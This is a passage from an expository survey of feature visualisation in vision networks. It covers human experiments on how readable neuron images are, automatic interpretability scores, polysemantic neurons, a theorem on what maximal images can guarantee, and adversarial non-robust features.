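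People scored above 50% without references because the main object in a photograph usually influences the network. Zimmermann and colleagues found that two rules would each score about 63% without using any information about the neuron. One always chooses the copy with the main object visible, and the other chooses the copy whose square covers the plainer region.

Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores, because two of the researchers did the task themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers. Even someone who understood a neuron perfectly might get some trials wrong, because a square of fixed size may cover more than the feature or only part of it, and for some photographs the two squares had similar effects on the activation. Accuracy tended to be higher when the effects differed more.

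### More models and harder photographs

Most work on optimised images had used a single network, Inception-V1, and researchers had tuned the method to it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the forced-choice task to nine models. They tested 767 neurons with about 30 people each and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. To keep the comparison fair, they adjusted the number of optimisation steps and the image diversity separately for each model.

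With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for every model. Larger models and larger training sets brought no practical improvement, and the newer architectures scored slightly lower than Inception-V1. Optimised images gave lower scores than photographs in every model where the researchers tried them. The researchers made none for the two vision transformers because they knew of no accepted way to do it (MACO came out the same year).

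A ResNet-50 trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input had significantly more readable optimised images than an ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers had expected this, since such a network has fewer directions in which meaningless noise raises an activation. The result suggests that noise accounts for some of the unreadable images in ordinary networks. Photographs were far more helpful than optimised images even for the adversarially trained network.

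These results come from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs lie at the extremes of the neuron's activations. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for two models, keeping the same reference images but using less extreme new photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell almost to chance with optimised reference images and also dropped sharply with reference photographs. It dropped further with reference photographs at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where the researchers did not test optimised images because the scores were already so low.

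The harder version would be unfair if a neuron's strongest activations formed a separate group with its own cause. The researchers checked and found that the distribution of activations tapers off smoothly, with no second peak at the top. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because two different causes can produce activations of overlapping size.

### How much neurons differ

Individual neurons varied widely around the 82% average. In the first experiment of 2020, people gave ten answers per neuron for each type of reference image. For some neurons all ten were right, and Borowski and colleagues thought that the images for these neurons showed clear object parts or shapes. The worst neuron for optimised images got four right answers out of ten with them, but nine with photographs. Another neuron got four with photographs and nine with optimised images.

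With only ten answers per neuron, a low score can occur by chance. If the true accuracy were 82% for all 45 neurons, there would be about a 15% chance that at least one of them scored four or lower. The reversals still suggest that a neuron can look unreadable with one kind of image and readable with another. The later comparison across models supports this. It found only a few models in which neurons that were easy with photographs also tended to be easy with optimised images.

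Borowski and colleagues examined the difficult neurons and listed several things that may have confused people. Sometimes the reference images were too varied, or their common feature matched no ordinary concept. Sometimes the decisive feature was tiny, such as an eye, or a new photograph shared features with both the strong and the weak references. One neuron in an early layer seemed to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes, which was clear in the photographs but surprisingly unclear in the optimised images. They also say they were often surprised when participants answered correctly. A correct answer doesn't guarantee that anyone could say what the neuron detects.

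The spread across neurons was less favourable in the covered-patch experiment, where accuracy was close to chance or just above it for most neurons. Accuracy was much higher for a few, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, and clearly below 50% for one neuron in an early layer. The type of reference image made little difference for most neurons, so higher accuracy on a neuron was usually not due to its optimised image.

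A neuron's depth in the network is a poor guide to how hard its images are to read. In the first experiment, scores showed no clear trend across layers, apart from being slightly lower in the lowest and highest layers tested. In the comparison of nine models, later layers were clearly easier only for the two models trained with CLIP, a method that learns from pairs of images and captions. Neither being active in one compact part of the image nor being rarely active predicted a neuron's score.

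### An automatic score in place of people

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 neurons in Inception-V1 with people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. To avoid this expense, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the human participants with DreamSim, a model trained to estimate how similar two images look to people.

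For each of the two new photographs, the method computes the average similarity *s* to the strongly activating references *E*<sup>+</sup> and to the weakly activating references *E*<sup>−</sup>, and takes the difference:

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

It then converts the two differences into a probability of choosing correctly,

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

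where *q*<sup>+</sup> is the new photograph that activates the neuron strongly and *q*<sup>−</sup> the one that activates it weakly. The function *σ* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 0.5, and *α* sets how quickly *p* moves away from 0.5. Suppose *q*<sup>+</sup> has a similarity of 0.5 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, so its difference is 0.2. If *q*<sup>−</sup> has similarities of 0.3 and 0.4, its difference is −0.1. Subtracting gives 0.3, which is positive, so *p* is above one half. The neuron's score is the average of *p* over 20 such trials.

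The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy for individual neurons, close to the 0.82 or so expected of a perfect predictor given the noise in the human data. In a more demanding test, Zimmermann and colleagues picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring neurons in both Inception-V1 and ResNet-50 before testing 236 people on them. The predicted average accuracies were 0.99 for the easiest neurons in both networks, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the hardest. Human accuracy was close to these predictions, which means people can barely read some neurons even from photographs.

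The researchers then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 models. Model averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91. The best-scoring neurons had similar scores in all models, with the 95th percentile at about 0.95, and most of the variation between models came from the lower-scoring neurons. In the models with the widest spread, the scores formed two groups, the smaller just above 0.5. The researchers suggest that the nearly unreadable neurons in this smaller group could explain most of the difference between model averages.

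Inception-V1 had the highest average score of all the networks. Both early experiments used it, so their accuracy figures probably make the methods look somewhat better than they are. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores (a correlation of about −0.5), but this compares different models and doesn't show that accuracy itself makes neurons harder to read. Within networks, the average score started high, fell over roughly the first fifth of the layers, rose again and dropped near the end. Wider convolutional and linear layers scored higher. This would fit the idea that each neuron represents fewer features when a layer has more neurons, but width also varies with depth and other design details.

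This survey used photographs as references, so it doesn't show how many neurons have unreadable optimised images. The researchers also applied the score to optimised images, but only to compare average scores for models that people had already judged. The correlation was 0.95, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the score works for the optimised images of individual neurons.

Readability scores also need careful interpretation. An untrained network with random weights scored above chance, apparently because many of its neurons responded to colour, which is easy to match. The survey left out neurons whose activation never changed across the training images, and these made up more than 5% of the neurons in 22 of the models.

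### Foundation models in 2026

The forced-choice task also has a weakness that affects all the scores based on it. Participants can rule out one photograph because it resembles the weak references, even if they don't know what the strong ones have in common. Colin and colleagues tested this in 2026 by replacing the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the neuron's range, which reveal almost nothing about what it detects. People still scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

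The 2023 comparison gave the ResNet 83% and the transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the order reverses, with the transformer about 27 points above its baseline and the ResNet 23. But simple subtraction favours the model with the lower baseline, because it has more room to improve. If participants who don't understand the neuron score *b* instead of 50%, the earlier conversion becomes *k* = (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), which gives roughly 57% for both models. The baselines matter, but the evidence for a reversal is weak.

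The locating and describing tasks in the main part of the study avoid the problem because participants have no second photograph to rule out. The 377 participants worked with sparse-autoencoder directions from the last layer of six vision transformers rather than single neurons. The researchers chose directions that mattered to the model's classification of particular images, and used MACO to generate the optimised images.

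| Model | Locating (50 = chance) | Fit of description | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The two supervised models learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, trained on broad data for many uses. A locating score of 50 means that the participant clicked where the feature's activation was only average for that photograph. Fit is the similarity, computed by CLIP, between a description and close-ups of the places where the feature was most active. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions were.

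ViT-B did better than all four foundation models of about the same size on locating, fit and agreement. Fit scores range only from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with images of unrelated features average 0.19, so some descriptions must have matched their features no better than an unrelated description would.

Colin and colleagues show examples of features for each combination of high or low confidence and high or low accuracy. The features low on both are the closest in the study to unreadable ones. Participants were unsure of their descriptions of these features, and the descriptions fit the close-ups poorly, even with photographs and heat maps to help. The paper doesn't report how many such features there were, so we can't estimate from them what share of a model's features people fail to understand.

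Colin and colleagues treat low confidence together with disagreement between participants as a sign that a feature is ambiguous. A feature may be ambiguous because its activation spreads over much of the image. Models with more compact features scored better on both locating and describing, and people shown a diffuse heat map have to guess what many regions have in common. With only six models, this is more a promising correlation than an explanation. It also concerns averages for whole models, so a particular feature that nobody could name may have been hard for another reason.

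The scoring can also cause a poor fit. If a participant finds an apt but unusual phrase for a strange texture, CLIP may not connect the phrase with the picture. Scoring the descriptions with six other models gave broadly similar results, so this probably doesn't affect the comparison between models much. It could still matter for individual features, especially patterns that have no everyday name.

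### What a low score leaves open

A low score may come from the image, the task or the neuron. The optimised images were probably the problem for the neuron with four right answers from them and nine from photographs. In the covered-patch task, a poorly chosen square can lower the score of a neuron that people understand. The hardest neurons in the automatic survey are more likely to be difficult in themselves, since people could barely read them even from photographs. But those people saw only the extremes of each neuron's activations, and someone who saw more of the range might have found a simple description.

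Separating these causes would require testing the same neurons with several image recipes and more than one task. If changing only the regulariser raised the score, the old image would have been at fault. If a neuron's scores were low with every recipe but high with photographs, that would suggest a more general problem with optimised images.

It seems that no one has published a count of the neurons that stay unreadable under every regulariser. The main human studies each used essentially one method, and the survey of 70 million neurons and Network Dissection's counts used only photographs. The closest to such a count for optimised images is the 2026 pilot with a diffusion model, which also tried only one method on its randomly chosen neurons.

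Cost is part of the reason. Testing all of Inception-V1 would cost $25,000 for each type of reference image, or about $100,000 for the four settings that Yosinski and colleagues chose in 2015. The automatic score could make this cheap, but someone would first have to check it against human answers for individual neurons' optimised images.

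## Why one maximal image can misrepresent a neuron

Some neurons respond strongly to several things that look nothing alike. Each run of activation maximisation produces only one image, which may mix these things together or leave some out. Even when a neuron responds to only one kind of thing, the image that activates it most can look unlike anything the network normally receives.

### Facets and unrelated concepts

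The output neuron for "grocery store" has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shopfront seen from the car park. These are facets, visually different forms of one concept. A polysemantic neuron, by contrast, responds to unrelated concepts.

Unit 55 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4e is a well-known polysemantic neuron. *Feature Visualization* optimised several images for it, pushing them to differ, and got cats, foxes and car bodies. Cats and foxes could both be facets of "furry animal face", but no reasonable category also includes cars. The article describes such neurons as representing "strange mixtures of ideas".

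The AlexNet copy that Yosinski and colleagues studied has an example of each kind in its fifth convolutional layer. The nine training images that most strongly activate channel 151 all show human faces, but the channel also responds to the faces of cats and lions. Widening the label "human faces" to "faces" would correct it. The top nine images for channel 2 show dog faces but none of the flowers it also responds to, and no small change to the label "dog faces" would cover both. The training set has about 1.3 million images, so the top nine are roughly seven in a million. A concept that activates a channel slightly less than the concept that activates it most can easily be missing from such a short list.

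Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends partly on which concepts people already have. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes a channel in a diffusion model whose dataset examples were all animals, but of several species, including dogs, cats and bears. Its optimised images mixed eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur. The paper calls the channel polysemantic, but one could also say that it detects animals, which have many facets. The images are a jumble under either description. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), which proposes splitting such channels, points out that activation maximisation was not designed to show several concepts at once.

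### An example with two patterns

A small calculation shows when the result is a mixture and when something goes missing. Let *u* and *v* be two patterns of pixels, for example a cat's face and the body of a car. Each has length 1, and they are perpendicular (*u* · *v* = 0), which means that adding some of one to an image doesn't change how well the image matches the other. The image *x* must also have length 1. Now compare two neurons:

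$$a_{sum}(x) = u\cdot x + v\cdot x, \qquad a_{max}(x) = \max(u\cdot x,\ v\cdot x)$$

The sum neuron adds its responses to the two patterns, and the max neuron takes whichever is larger.

| Image | Sum neuron | Max neuron |
|---|---|---|
| *u* (cat) | 1 | 1 |
| *v* (car) | 1 | 1 |
| (*u* + *v*)/√2 (blend) | 1.41 | 0.71 |

Dividing by √2 keeps the length of the blend at 1, so the blend matches each pattern with a strength of 0.71. The sum neuron responds most strongly to this blend, so its optimised image is part cat and part car even if no photograph contains both. The max neuron responds less to the blend than to either pattern alone. Its optimised image shows only a cat or only a car, depending on where the search started.

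If every photograph contained one pattern or the other but never both, the two neurons would have identical activations on all photographs, and so identical dataset examples. Their optimised images would still reveal a real difference between them, but one that never affects how they respond to photographs. The blend is what activates the sum neuron most, and it misleads only people who expect it to look like the photographs that activate the neuron most.

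Suppose the sum neuron counts *u* twice as much as *v*. Photographs of cats score 2 and photographs of cars score 1, so the top nine will all show cats. The optimised image is proportional to 2*u* + *v*, which is a cat with a fainter car mixed in. This would produce what Yosinski and colleagues saw in channel 2, where the flowers were absent from the top photographs but partly visible in the optimised images. However, a real channel's response is more complicated than a weighted sum of two patterns.

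As a neuron responds to more patterns, its optimised image becomes harder to read even though the activation rises. If a neuron adds its responses to *n* perpendicular patterns, the image reaches an activation of √*n* but contains each pattern at a strength of only 1/√*n*. With nine patterns, the activation is 3 and each pattern has a third of its full strength. A strong image prior could prevent this by treating blends as improbable, but the sum neuron's image might then show only the cat, which is easier to read but less complete.

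### Starting the search from different photographs

One remedy is to choose where the search begins. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, suspected that without guidance, different areas of an image drift towards different facets. For an output neuron of CaffeNet, their method works like this:

1. Collect the training photographs of the class, about 1,300 of them.
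2. Run each one through the network and record the activations of a late layer with 4,096 neurons.
3. Compress these 4,096 numbers to 50, and then to two, so that every photograph becomes a point on a flat map where similar photographs tend to lie close together.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters.
5. In each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximisation ten times, starting from each average in turn instead of from noise.

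A hidden neuron doesn't correspond to a class, so they started with the 1,000 photographs, or patches of photographs, that activated it most out of a set of 50,000.

The optimised images for the "bell pepper" neuron showed a single red pepper on white, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. Those for the "movie theater" neuron showed rows of seats inside and a façade outside. Hidden neurons in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed increasingly, at first in rotation and colour and later in the number and kind of objects. These hidden-layer examples are hand-picked.

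In a further experiment, they started searches from mixtures, in varying proportions, of two photographs from different clusters of the same class. For ostriches, one photograph showed heads close up against blue sky and the other showed distant birds on a grassy plain. Most searches ended with one scene or the other, and few with a hybrid. The max neuron would behave the same way, because a small step from the blend towards either pattern raises its activation.

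Some neurons in the fully connected hidden layers behaved more like the sum neuron, and for these, using ten starting points is no better than using one. One responded to turtles and scuba divers, but also to sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. Whether the search started from an average of faces or of vehicles, it ended with nearly the same picture, which resembled a turtle wearing goggles. For another neuron, the search kept producing a yellow dog combined with a bathtub.

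The resemblance to the sum neuron doesn't prove that this neuron adds up unrelated responses. Nguyen and colleagues considered other explanations for the turtle with goggles. The clusters may have been impure, or the neuron may represent something abstract such as "underwater". Or it may respond to a rounded outline like that of goggles, which most of the photographs contained in some form, and so have only one visual preference. They tried two methods for marking the pixels responsible for the activation, but one gave very noisy results and the other highlighted the outlines of quite different objects, so the question stayed open.

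The method can also miss a facet of an output neuron. The search produced a whole pepper even when it started from a stuffed or cut-open one. Perhaps the network never learned to associate stuffing with peppers, in which case the image correctly omits it. Or whole peppers may be so common in the training data that the search moves towards them from almost any starting point. The result doesn't show which explanation is correct.

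The researcher also has to choose the number of clusters. Ten clusters give ten starting points whether the neuron has two facets or thirty, and Nguyen and colleagues describe finding the true number as an open problem. The choice of photographs matters just as much. When the team applied the version for hidden neurons to the "ostrich" output neuron, some clusters contained lizards or wild dogs. The set of 50,000 has only 50 photographs per class, so at least 950 of the top 1,000 must show something else. The search often moved away from these starting images and still produced an ostrich.

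Starting from photographs also brings some of their content into the optimised image. The average image for "milk can" had a blurry brown surface, which the search turned into a table. The table is a sensible setting for a milk can, but it doesn't show that the neuron responds to tables.

### Pushing the images apart

*Feature Visualization* judged that this method "had limited success" and suggested a simpler one. It optimises several images together and adds a diversity term, which rewards them for being different. For each image one computes a table *G*, with an entry for every pair of channels *i* and *j* in some layer:

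$$G_{ij} = \sum_{p} c_i(p)\,c_j(p)$$

Here *c*<sub>i</sub>(*p*) is the activation of channel *i* at position *p*. An entry is large if the two channels are strongly active in the same places. If we write the table for image *a* as one long list *g*<sub>a</sub>, the diversity term is

$$C = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

The fraction is 1 when two images have the same pattern of co-active channels and falls towards 0 as their patterns have less in common. The search maximises *C* together with the neuron's activation. *G* adds up all positions, so moving the same cat from left to right hardly changes it, and the search has to find a different texture or object.

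A term that rewards differences between the images revealed four kinds of curve for one neuron in layer mixed4a and several kinds of ball for one in mixed5a. It also produced the separate cats, foxes and cars for unit 55. The article warns that the term can add unrelated things, such as eyes, and can make the images differ in unnatural ways. For the ball neuron, it doesn't necessarily put a football in one image and a tennis ball in another, which is the split one might want.

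The example with *u* and *v* helps to explain the unrelated additions. For simplicity, suppose that we want two images to be perpendicular to each other. The pair *u* and *v* meets this condition, and each activates the sum neuron at 1. Now let *z* be another pattern of length 1, perpendicular to both, that the neuron ignores entirely. The images

$$x_1 = \frac{u+v}{2} + \frac{z}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{u+v}{2} - \frac{z}{\sqrt{2}}$$

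also have length 1, are also perpendicular, and also activate the neuron at 1 each. The search has no reason to prefer the clean separation into cat and car over two blends that differ only in an irrelevant pattern. For the max neuron it does have a reason. The pair *u* and *v* scores 1 each, whereas two versions of *u* with *z* added and subtracted would score only 0.71 each. The diversity term is therefore most reliable for neurons with alternative preferences, and least reliable for those whose responses add up, which are the ones most likely to have a jumbled image in the first place.

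Newer image priors haven't removed the problem. Görgün and colleagues show four MACO images for ResNet-50 neurons that respond strongly to unrelated concepts, next to separate VITAL images of those concepts. The examples show that MACO can still mix concepts in one image, but four are too few to tell how often it does.

### Scoring neurons for unrelated preferences

It would help to know in advance which neurons need more than one image. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, a preprint, propose a score for this. It uses photographs only. They take the 50 image patches that activate a channel most, convert each into a list of numbers with CLIP, and sort the lists into between two and five clusters. They then measure three things:

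- *S* is high if the clusters are compact and well separated. For each patch they compute (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is its average distance to the other patches in its cluster and *b* its average distance to the nearest other cluster, and then average over the patches.
- *Q* is high if the clusters match the class labels of the photographs.
- *D* is high if each cluster fits one verbal description clearly better than the next best.

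"Null-calibrated" means that they compare each measure with the values it takes on scrambled data. They convert the result to a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for chance level, and multiply:

$$\text{PSI} = \hat S\,\hat Q\,\hat D$$

A neuron at chance level on all three scores 0.125, and one with 0.9 on all three scores 0.73.

In a ResNet-50, the median channel in the last of the network's four main stages scored higher than three quarters of the channels in the stage before. One high-scoring channel had patches with vertical, column-like structures and patches with foliage, in a ratio of 54 to 46. A channel that responded only to dog faces scored lower.

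The score has serious problems. To scramble the data for *S*, Gupta and Kumar rotate all the lists of numbers together. This leaves every distance unchanged, so the clusters remain exactly as good as before. The comparison therefore seems unable to detect anything, yet they report that *S* separates real neurons from scrambled ones perfectly. They also give conflicting values for the full index's separation in the last stage, 0.599 in the text and 0.987 in a table, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

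The index also doesn't distinguish well between facets of one concept and unrelated concepts. *Q* would be high for a dog detector whose clusters happened to match different breeds. *D* is computed for each cluster separately, so two clusters could both fit "dog face" and still score well. The descriptions include each concept in six wordings, so the best and next-best match may even be the same concept.

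Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring channels by replacing the patch that most activated each one. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 relative to the channel's usual range, while one from the channel's other cluster lowered it. They take this as evidence that the clusters are real. But patches from both clusters were among the channel's 50 strongest, so a polysemantic channel should respond well to either, and the patch's surroundings may have caused the difference.

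The ranking of neurons was also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 produced a ranking that correlated with the original at only about 0.42, and changing the model that reads the descriptions produced a rank correlation of about 0.21 for *D*. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that the method depends on CLIP and that the top 50 patches may miss concepts that activate a neuron moderately. Calibrating against chance is sound, but this version isn't yet reliable for finding or counting polysemantic neurons.

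### Maxima beyond the reach of photographs

Even when a neuron has only one preference, its maximal image can mislead, because optimisation can push activation far above its usual level. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, the optimised image raised the face region's predicted activity about four times as high as a portrait photograph did. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, the channel that mixed animal parts reached an activation of 14.3, compared with a normal range of 3 to 5, and another channel reached 11.7, compared with 2.5 to 3.5.

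A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean anything is wrong. Suppose a neuron responds only to the pattern *u*, and a typical photograph of length 1 matches *u* with a strength of 0.25 because the rest of it is background. An optimised image of the same length contains only *u*, so it activates the neuron four times as strongly and still shows clearly what the neuron detects. Similarly, the face-region image was still recognisable as a face.

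A maximal image can misrepresent a neuron when the extra activation comes from patterns that photographs don't contain. At one stage of the diffusion process, the second channel in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* produced shapes like butterflies. At two other stages it produced noise that changed with the random starting image. The paper concludes that the search had succeeded in activating the channel and had found unnatural maxima of a polysemantic direction. The activations support the first claim, but regularisers that are too weak can also produce noise for a neuron with one clear preference, as the "bell pepper" neuron showed.

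The gap between optimised images and photographs also depends on the network's training. Geirhos and colleagues found a large gap in an ordinary ResNet-50 and a smaller one in a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small adversarial changes, where a photograph activated some neurons slightly more than the optimised image did. This fits the human experiments, in which such a network's optimised images were more readable.

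### Do optimised images take the same path?

High activation at the target neuron doesn't show how the network produced it. Geirhos and colleagues showed that people can build networks whose optimised images reveal nothing about how the networks behave on photographs. They then asked whether something similar happens in a network that nobody has tampered with.

Their reasoning was that a good optimised image of a cat should activate paw, ear and fur detectors in earlier layers, just as photographs of cats do. They therefore measured, for every layer of Inception-V1, how similar the activations are for three kinds of pairs:

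- two photographs of the same class
- two photographs of different classes
- a photograph and an optimised image of the same class

The measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is high when the same neurons are relatively active for both images. To make the layers comparable, they rescaled it:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{r_{opt} - r_{diff}}{r_{same} - r_{diff}}$$

A similarity of 1 means that an optimised image is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to each other, and 0 means that it is no more similar to them than a photograph of another class is. For example, if two cat photographs had a correlation of 0.4, a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph 0.2, and a cat photograph and the optimised cat image 0.22, the similarity would be 0.1.

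The similarity was close to 0 throughout roughly the first two thirds of the layers. It rose in the last third, closer to the neuron that the search was trying to activate. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

A reviewer objected that any unusual image would fail this test, so the researchers repeated the comparison with two other collections of photographs. One had the same classes but was somewhat harder for classifiers, and the other, NINCO, contained only objects from outside the 1,000 classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class were still far more similar to each other than optimised images were to photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change in the kind of photograph therefore isn't enough to explain the result, though optimised images may be much further from the training data than NINCO is.

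The main limitation is that the check covers only one network, one way of making the images and the neurons in the last layer. Geirhos and colleagues used ten random classes with ten optimised images each, because comparing everything would have taken about 1,800 years. The result might be better or worse for neurons in middle layers, which have fewer layers below them.

Layout may also explain part of the difference. The comparison treats every position in a layer separately, whereas optimised images often repeat a motif across the whole image. An optimised image could therefore activate the right channels in the wrong places and get a low score. Photographs of one class also differ in layout, but many have a single object near the centre.

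A high score wouldn't prove that an image is faithful either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. An optimised image with a realistic cow on grass would pass the check, and people would probably conclude that the neuron detects cows.

### What two extremes can guarantee

A better search or a better prior might improve these results, so Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a perfect search could guarantee. Let *f*(*x*) be a neuron's activation for the image *x*. Suppose someone knows the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with both values, *f*<sub>min</sub> and *f*<sub>max</sub>, and uses any rule they like to predict *f* for new images.

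One safe rule is always to predict the midpoint, (*f*<sub>min</sub> + *f*<sub>max</sub>)/2. Its error can never exceed half the range:

$$\frac{f_{max} - f_{min}}{2}$$

This rule does not use the two images. By the theorem, for many kinds of function, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any neuron, another function of the same kind has the same two extreme images and values, and the rule's worst error on that function is at least half the range.

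The proof uses two simple functions. Both take a single number between 0 and 1 as input, with the lowest activation, 0, at *x* = 0 and the highest, 1, at *x* = 1. The first function stays at 0 until *x* = 0.5 and then rises in a straight line to 1. The second rises in a straight line to 1 by *x* = 0.5 and then stays there. At *x* = 0.5, the first is 0 and the second is 1. The rule uses only the extremes, so it must make the same prediction for both functions, and it will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A prediction of 0.8, for example, would be wrong by 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other.

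Knowing more about the function helps less than one might expect.

| What is known about the function | Error that no rule can guarantee to beat |
|---|---|
| Nothing | half the range |
| It is a neural network, including one that fits its training data as well as possible | half the range |
| It consists of straight pieces (piecewise affine) | half the range |
| It never falls as the inputs rise, or never rises (monotonic) | half the range |
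| It has a known limit on its steepness | half the range, unless the limit is tight |
| It curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl (convex) | a quarter of the range |
| It is one straight slope with several inputs (affine) | half the range in some cases, none in others |
| It is a straight line with one input, or constant | none |

The researchers proved a figure of a quarter for the convex case, but the true figure may be higher. Even the easier task of deciding whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum has no guaranteed solution for the first four rows or for convex functions.

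Even a function with a single slope can be hard to identify from its maximal image, because pixel values are limited. Take an image with two pixels, each between 0 and 1, and compare the functions *x*<sub>1</sub> and 1 − *x*<sub>2</sub>. Both reach their minimum of 0 when the first pixel is dark and the second bright, and their maximum of 1 when the first is bright and the second dark. But if both pixels are bright, the first function gives 1 and the second gives 0. Geirhos and colleagues note that without limits on pixel values, or with a suitable regulariser, one could recover the slope more reliably, much as we recovered the weights from the optimised image in the earlier linear example.

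Showing more images doesn't solve the problem in general. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the result extends to the strongest dataset examples, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ close to those peaks. The same reasoning applies to ten facets from multifaceted visualisation or four images from the diversity term, which may well improve people's guesses but can't guarantee correct ones.

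#### How much the worst case matters

In the forced-choice experiments, people who saw optimised images did clearly better than chance. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies only that they would have been wrong about some other function with the same extremes, not that predictions usually fail. Their way of interpreting the images may suit the neurons that training produces. Their task, which used extreme photographs, was also easier than predicting a neuron's activation for an arbitrary image.

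The important question is therefore whether training tends to produce well-behaved neurons, and Geirhos and colleagues don't answer it. They point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, so we can't dismiss them as strange cases that no network would learn. But this doesn't show that networks learn them often. Answering the question would require a much better theory of what training on real data produces.

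They did find a hint that simpler neurons are easier to read. For 84 neurons of Inception-V1, they started from strongly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient's direction turned in the first steps of the search. Neurons with smaller turns tended to score higher in the human experiments (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the score). The straightness of the whole search path had almost no correlation with the score (0.02). They call the evidence very preliminary.

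Despite these results, the researchers still recommend optimised images in their paper for exploration, though not for confirming a hypothesis, and advise combining them with dataset examples. In the accompanying conference poster, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues also suggest using them to generate hypotheses. For example, the traces of flowers in channel 2's optimised images would be a reason to test the network on photographs of flowers.

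## Patterns the network uses that people cannot name

Even when a neuron responds to a single pattern and its optimised image shows that pattern correctly, people may not recognise it. Some of these patterns are easy to see but have no everyday name, and others are too faint for people to notice.

### One pattern or several

The optimised image may not show whether a neuron detects one pattern that people cannot name or several unrelated things (a polysemantic neuron), since either kind can produce a jumbled image. Editing the photographs that activate the neuron helps more. Suppose half show cats and half show cars. If the neuron responds separately to cat faces and car bodies, the part that matters in the cat photographs has no counterpart in the car photographs. But the neuron may instead detect two bright spots above a dark bar, which could be eyes above a mouth or headlights above a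 grille. In that case, removing this arrangement lowers the activation for every photograph, and drawing it on a blank background activates the neuron.

Someone has to guess the shared pattern before running this test. If nobody does, the neuron will seem polysemantic. This may have happened with the neuron whose image resembled a turtle wearing goggles.

Images that activate a neuron weakly can also help show whether it has more than one meaning. If it does, we would expect some of them to be unrelated to its main pattern. *Curve Detectors*, a study of Inception-V1 neurons that respond to curved lines, examined dataset examples at different levels of activation. The weak ones included straight edges and angles, which resemble curves, and the article concludes that the neurons have no second meaning.

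### Signals too small to see

An adversarial example is an image with a change too small for people to notice that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many such changes alter real signals in the data. They define a feature *f* as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, the feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

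$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small change *δ* that an adversary may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

A small example, based on their mathematical model, shows how a faint signal can be the better clue. Suppose each image consists of two numbers, which average (1, 0.2) in one class and (−1, −0.2) in the other. Within a class, the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.01. The first number's average is one standard deviation from zero, and the second's is two, so the second number predicts the class better. But a change of 0.4 is enough to move it from one class's average to the other's, while the first number would need a change of 2. If *μ* = (1, 0.2) and Σ is the matrix of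 variances, the best classifier has the weights

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\mu = (1,\ 20)$$

An optimised image of fixed size would consist almost entirely of the second number, but people comparing typical images of the two classes would mainly notice the first.

To find out whether real photographs contain such signals, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong:

1. Take a training image, for example of a cat, and choose a target class, for example "truck".
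2. Change the image very slightly until an ordinary classifier takes it for a truck.
3. Label it "truck", even though people still see a cat.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

In one version, the target class was random. In the other, it followed a fixed rule, so all cats received the same wrong label.

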